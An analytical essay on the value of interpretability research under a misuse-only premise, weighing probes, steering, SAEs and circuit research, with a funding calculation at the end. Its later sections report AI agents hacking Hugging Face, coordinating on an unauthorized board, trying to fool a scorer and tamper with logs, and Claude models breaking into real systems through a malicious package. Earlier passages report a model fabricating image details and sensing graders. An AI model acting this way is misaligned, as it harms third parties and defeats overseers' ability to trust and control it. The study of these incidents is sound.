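In one such case, a user asked about an image that was missing from the conversation. The model described the image in detail, while the autoencoder's output repeatedly indicated that the model was making the details up. In another, the model had to search a knowledge base exhaustively but gave up after one attempt. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating its token budget as almost exhausted, although it had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic warns that such descriptions are not reliable readings of the model's thoughts.

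The system card also reports that the model often represented the fact that a grader would score its work, usually without mentioning it. This was more common in some training tasks than in others, and probes showed the same difference. An attempt to measure it with SAEs failed. When Anthropic used steering to suppress these representations, the model received lower scores from the graders, and it less often drew attention to its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions. This suggests that awareness of the grader had contributed to those habits, which Anthropic considers mostly superficial. Anthropic made these measurements on a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released.

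These findings show what a model's output left out about particular actions. They are useful for correcting its training, but none of them amounts to a lasting hidden goal, and finding nothing wouldn't have proved that the model had no such goal.

Anthropic based its overall judgment largely on the model's behavior. It rated the model about as aligned as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly less aligned than Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with limited availability. It considered the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

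White-box methods mainly helped Anthropic decide how far to trust its behavioral tests. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the model's behavior generally changed little. This was one of several reasons for Anthropic's confidence, along with realistic test data from inside the company and experience with similar models already in use. Interpretability supported the decision to release the model but couldn't have justified it alone. This is a much smaller role than interpretability would have in the exhaustive examination of a model's internals that Shah and colleagues discussed in 2025.

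Laboratories now use activation probes to screen their models' own conduct as well as to detect misuse. A company that runs misuse probes on a model already has much of what it needs to run other probes on the same activations, and better training methods can improve both kinds. However, the labels used to train misuse probes can't be reused to train probes for hidden goals, because a biologist who can recognize a dangerous request can't tell from the same conversation whether the model has a goal of its own.

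## How much of mechanistic interpretability keeps its value if only misuse matters?

If only misuse matters, plain probes, the simplest part of interpretability research, would keep their value because they would still save companies a great deal of compute. Audits for hidden goals, the most ambitious part, would lose most of their value because there would be almost nothing left for them to find. The other methods fall in between, mostly because methods that need fewer resources can already do the same work against misuse.

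Few people think that only misuse matters, but some would address it before alignment. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* says current research focuses too much on alignment, and proposes reinvesting in alignment once people are sure they can avoid existential risks from misuse and gross negligence.

### The agenda, line by line

The table compares each line of research with a method that takes fewer resources and could do the same job against misuse. The ratings in the last column are judgments based on the evidence so far.

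| Research | Possible use against misuse | Cheaper competitor | Value under the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probes | Screen every exchange for harmful requests | Keyword lists, which are much cruder | Stays |
| Steering | Suppress hazardous abilities in a suspicious conversation; bring out a model's full abilities in a test | Refusing or switching to a weaker model; fine-tuning before the test | Shrinks |
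| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Find bad cues in a detector's training data; discover unlabeled kinds of misuse | Reading the texts that a probe scores highest | Shrinks |
| Circuits and attribution graphs | Explain why a jailbreak works | Collecting jailbreaks and retraining the classifier | Mostly disappears |
| Localization | Remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model | Filtering the training data | Shrinks, unless the methods improve |
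| Activation-to-text methods | Help investigate flagged conversations | Reading the conversation and the model's written reasoning | Mostly disappears |
| Auditing for goals | Find behavior that a saboteur planted | Securing and searching the training data | Disappears, except against sabotage |

In a companion piece to its essay on pragmatic interpretability, Google DeepMind proposes plain probes (also called dense probes, because they read all the activations instead of a few features) as a first layer for detecting scheming, deception and sabotage by a model. If only misuse matters, nobody needs that layer. The case for using probes to screen users' requests is unaffected, and they still need work, especially on disguised requests.

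Steering could suppress hazardous knowledge during a conversation, but a company would first need a detector to identify which conversations to steer. Once it has that detector, refusing to answer or switching to a weaker model is simpler than steering.

Steering may be more useful in tests. The main example in Google DeepMind's essay is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests until researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. The rate of misaligned behavior then rose to roughly 8%. If only misuse matters, that result loses most of its importance, but companies still have to measure dangerous abilities. A model that performs below its ability would lead its developer to underestimate what a malicious user could get from it. Google DeepMind suggests that methods using a model's internals could detect or prevent deliberate underperformance.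 A model without aims would have no motive to underperform, though training it to refuse could also lower its test results. Developers can usually undo the effect of that training by fine-tuning a copy for the test.

SAEs are still useful for finding mistakes in training data, although an ordinary probe can find some of the same mistakes. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, for instance if customers start misusing a model in a way that no label covers.

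Circuit research suffers more. Its main product for large models is the attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt contributed to each other and to the next token. Google DeepMind explains why such graphs don't work well on models that reason at length before answering. A model with about 50 layers can perform roughly 100 steps in sequence for each token. Over 1,000 tokens of reasoning, that becomes

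100 × 1,000 = 100,000 steps

because each new token depends on the ones before it. An attribution graph follows only the steps behind a single token. If the model writes "wait" and abandons a wrong approach, the graph for its final answer may show only that it copied the answer from its own notes.

Serious misuse increasingly looks like this too, since an AI agent can spend many hours on a cyberattack. Even a good explanation of one step might not show how an attacker got the model to carry out the whole plan. The company usually doesn't need that explanation to respond. Anthropic, for example, trained a new classifier to block the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported.

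Localization has the widest gap between how valuable success would be and what has been achieved so far. If only misuse matters, removing knowledge becomes more important, because a company can't monitor downloaded copies of its model. But most attempts to find knowledge in a trained model have failed, and filtering the training data keeps much of it out from the start. A reliable way to locate knowledge would still help with models that already exist, and with hazards that developers discover only after training.

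Activation-to-text methods add less because a user's request is already text. A description of the activations might help if the user has encoded the request in a cipher that the model can read. But if the activations represent what the request means, a probe can probably detect it too, without generating roughly 500 tokens for every token it examines.

If only misuse matters, auditing for hidden goals loses almost all its value, except for detecting sabotage. An employee or an intruder could train a model to insert security flaws whenever it works for a particular customer. This would count as misuse because the harmful goal is a person's. The published audits concern planted behavior, which is less of a limitation here because a saboteur also plants behavior. However, a saboteur would try to keep documents describing that behavior out of the training data.

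### Would understanding a model stop every jailbreak?

Amodei makes the strongest claim for using interpretability against misuse. He hopes to systematically block all jailbreaks as part of a larger program to build an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. In April 2025 he said he would "bet strongly" on reaching that point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer-term goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

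Blocking all jailbreaks is much harder than detecting most problems. Someone would have to show that no prompt of any length gets harmful help from the model. This is hard for the same reason as showing that a model contains no deceptive circuit, because both require proving an absence. The existing cascades stop most jailbreaks without an explanation of the model.

Amodei's other hope, to find out what dangerous knowledge a model has, is more realistic. A developer could use that information to help decide whether to publish a model's weights. But behavioral tests are an alternative here too. Deeb and Roger's retraining test, for example, exposed hidden knowledge without reading any activations.

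The essay's urgency comes mainly from a different worry. Amodei expects future systems to be capable of so much autonomy that he considers it unacceptable not to know how they work. He suggests that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead over China to give interpretability time to catch up. Someone who thinks models are only tools has reason to want better safeguards in that time, but not necessarily better explanations of how models work.

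### Judging research by measurable tasks

Google DeepMind's December 2025 essay offers a way to test claims like Amodei's on current models. According to its executive summary, researchers should choose a "North Star", an important step toward making advanced AI go well, and a proxy task that gives them measurable feedback on their progress toward it. They should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

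These rules suit misuse better than the team's own purpose. For a misuse monitor, the proxy can be very close to the goal, because researchers can ask specialists to write disguised weapons requests, mix them with ordinary traffic and count the monitor's errors. A proxy for detecting strategic deception may measure something else, since nobody has reliable labels for real strategic deception.

A funder who thought only misuse mattered could adopt the Google DeepMind team's method of choosing projects and still reject most of the projects. The team describes four ways interpretability could help: working out whether a harmful action came from scheming or confusion, supporting other areas of safety research, preventing seriously misaligned actions, and influencing training. All four are mainly about models that misbehave, though the companion piece mentions catastrophic misuse as another problem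 that better probes could help with.

Critics object that the method would prevent important discoveries. One commenter on the essay asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world, and to drop any plan that wouldn't work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical improvements. The team agrees that some of the field should pursue undirected research, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. Nanda recommends checking exploratory work after about two weeks to see whether any objective task confirms that the finding is true and useful.

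The history of probes supports the critics to some extent. Probes began as a research tool, and companies only later turned them into safeguards. Strictly requiring research to be useful against misuse might have ruled out that early work. But the team's experience with SAEs is evidence against the critics. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and later concluded that it would have learned more from practical tasks, including the tests in which probes outperformed SAEs.

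Yogesh raises a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Interpretability can be judged by whether it helps people understand a model or by whether it changes a result they care about. Yogesh argues that the second standard takes over when researchers try to use both. They do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to compete with methods that don't require it. The methods that win this comparison survive even if they explain nothing. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions can be made up and don't show which part of an activation produced them.

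The objection has little force against misuse probes, which need little computation because they work with the model's internals. The premise that only misuse matters also removes the conflict between judging methods by the understanding they provide and judging them by their effect on misuse, since it gives understanding no value apart from that effect. The objection is much stronger against activation-to-text methods, which need a lot of computation and don't yet provide explanations that anyone can fully trust.

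### The case against explaining models from the bottom up

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is the wrong kind of science for AI. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. Such an explanation has to leave out almost everything, including the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer.

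Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. For example, a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find components involved in one task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to get fewer resources.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University disputes the argument that neural networks are too complex to explain. He argues that they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on explaining. His comparison is a fair answer to the claim that explanation is impossible in principle. It is less reassuring about how long explanation will take, since biologists have been at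 work for centuries.

Unusual cases matter even more for misuse than for ordinary errors, because a jailbreak is an unusual case that someone has searched for. If an explanation covers 99% of a model's behavior, an attacker will look in the remaining 1%. Attackers will also look for inputs that a probe misses, but developers can collect the attacks that got through and retrain the probe within days.

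In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering as an alternative, which studies and changes patterns across many neurons without first explaining the individual parts. Probes and steering fit this description, so they are arguing for one kind of work on a model's internals over another. They also credit representation engineering with making models unlearn dual-use knowledge, but RMU, the best-known method of this kind, left most of the knowledge recoverable. On misuse, their criticism of the bottom-up program is therefore stronger than their evidence that representation engineering should replace it in every task.

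### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defends ambitious interpretability research in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioral tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a small clue that can be misleading, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from present ones, and thinks people who know why a safeguard works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

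Gao also reports progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does so in small models that it trains to be easy to understand, and he admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding.

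A commenter on Gao's post replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model absorbs so much detail from the world. To answer even one question about a model perfectly, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in it that makes the answer wrong. Models can also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes partial explanations less reliable. The commenter still wanted the field to include ambitious work, since it might provide new tools and its results may apply to very different systems.

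Another commenter gave an argument that depends heavily on who the adversary is. If developers use a signal from inside a model to correct its training, the model may learn to misbehave in ways that the signal doesn't pick up. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade. This is a serious reason to want more than probes when looking for hidden goals. Against misuse it has much less force, because a customer can change the prompt but can't retrain a hosted model to hide its activations. (A company could still create the problem itself by training its model to lower the probe's score.)

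Gao's own arguments are also weaker if only misuse matters. His debugger is most useful when two explanations predict the same behavior, as when a model may be either scheming or honest. A specialist can judge a request for nerve agent instructions by reading it. Durable knowledge is also less useful to someone who can recalibrate a probe each time a company releases a new model. Basic research could still lead to better safeguards against misuse, but its defenders would have to rely on that general hope, since their more specific arguments concern misaligned models.

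### Harm without a malicious user

All of these ratings depend on the premise that only misuse matters, and events in 2026 have made that premise harder to defend. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, without any customer asking them to.

Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick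 the scorer into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings in a post with the same title.

The agents could already work out the answers themselves, so the investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring system, not to steal an answer key. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

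Anthropic has published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

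Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real at only about 1% of its actions. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped the model in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if three turns had passed since the reminder.

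Anthropic concludes that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight.

These cases don't fit misuse, because no person wanted the harm. They don't fit a long-held hidden goal either, because the Claude models were pursuing the task they had been given. The agents at OpenAI come closer, since their developers hadn't intended them to try to fool the scorer, but that objective was tied to the evaluation and they might not carry it into other work.

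Someone who holds the misuse-only premise can reply that these were accidents with dangerous tools. People had told the models to practice hacking, removed the usual safeguards and failed to isolate the models properly. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened with proper isolation, and none of them was a catastrophe. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the premise rests on the idea that a model does what its user directs, and these models did a good deal that nobody had directed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to give up its exercise, couldn't because of a fault in the test software, and went on to break into a third party's machine.

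If more than misuse matters, interpretability should become more useful, and the incidents raise the kind of question it is supposed to answer. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it relied too much on what the models had written. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

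So far, however, reading activations has contributed little to the answers. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these the natural language autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence of unspoken doubts. It puts more trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to later questions, although both have obvious limits. In its most informative experiments, Anthropic edited the transcript and reran the model, which requires no access to activations.

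Anthropic found in hindsight that Fable 5's cyber classifiers, a misuse safeguard whose first stage is a probe, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated. A detector that judges activity regardless of who wanted it can therefore stop some harm that involves no malicious user. But the exercises consisted of hacking, so the classifiers might have blocked them even if the models had stayed within bounds, which is why testers turn such classifiers off.

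### Choosing without knowing which risk matters

A funder doesn't have to decide whether the premise is true, only how likely it is. Suppose a sum of money would buy one of two programs, with these invented values:

| | Only misuse matters | Other risks matter too |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10 | 4 |
| Circuit research | 1 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability that only misuse matters, the expected values are

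probes = 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*

circuit research = *p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 9*p*

They are equal when 15*p* = 6, so *p* = 0.4. A funder who thinks the premise has a 60% chance of being true should choose probes, at 7.6 against 4.6 for circuit research. A funder who thinks the chance is 20% should choose circuit research, at 8.2 against 5.2.

The values for circuit research apply only if it works. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, says Nanda's view of the field moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Suppose circuit research has a 50% chance of success and is worth nothing if it fails. Its expected value is then 5 − 4.5*p*, and the break-even probability falls from 0.4 to about 0.1. If the chance of success is below 40%, probes have the higher expected value even for a funder who is certain that the premise is false.

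The example also accounts for only some of the spillover, the benefit that work on one risk has for the other. The value of 4 for probes includes some, but it is a guess. If Anthropic's classifiers can stop reckless models as well as malicious users, that value might be 6, which would lower the break-even point to 0.31. Spillover in the other direction would raise the break-even point. If circuit research led to better detectors and was worth 3 under the premise instead of 1, the break-even point would be 0.46 with probes still at 4.

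Neglectedness could change the choice more. The values should measure what additional money achieves. Companies already have a commercial reason to pay for probes, which save them compute, so a charity's contribution might only replace money that a company would have spent. Outside money may make a larger difference in circuit research, which brings in less revenue, though Google DeepMind says it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

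Finally, the example treats the choice as all or nothing, although the first million dollars spent on a program usually achieves more than the tenth. Suppose each program's value grows with the square root of its share of the budget. If probes get a share *x*, the total at *p* = 0.6 is

7.6√*x* + 4.6√(1 − *x*)

This is highest when *x* / (1 − *x*) = (7.6 / 4.6)², or about 2.7, so probes get 73% of the budget and circuit research gets 27%. At the break-even probability of 0.4, each gets half.
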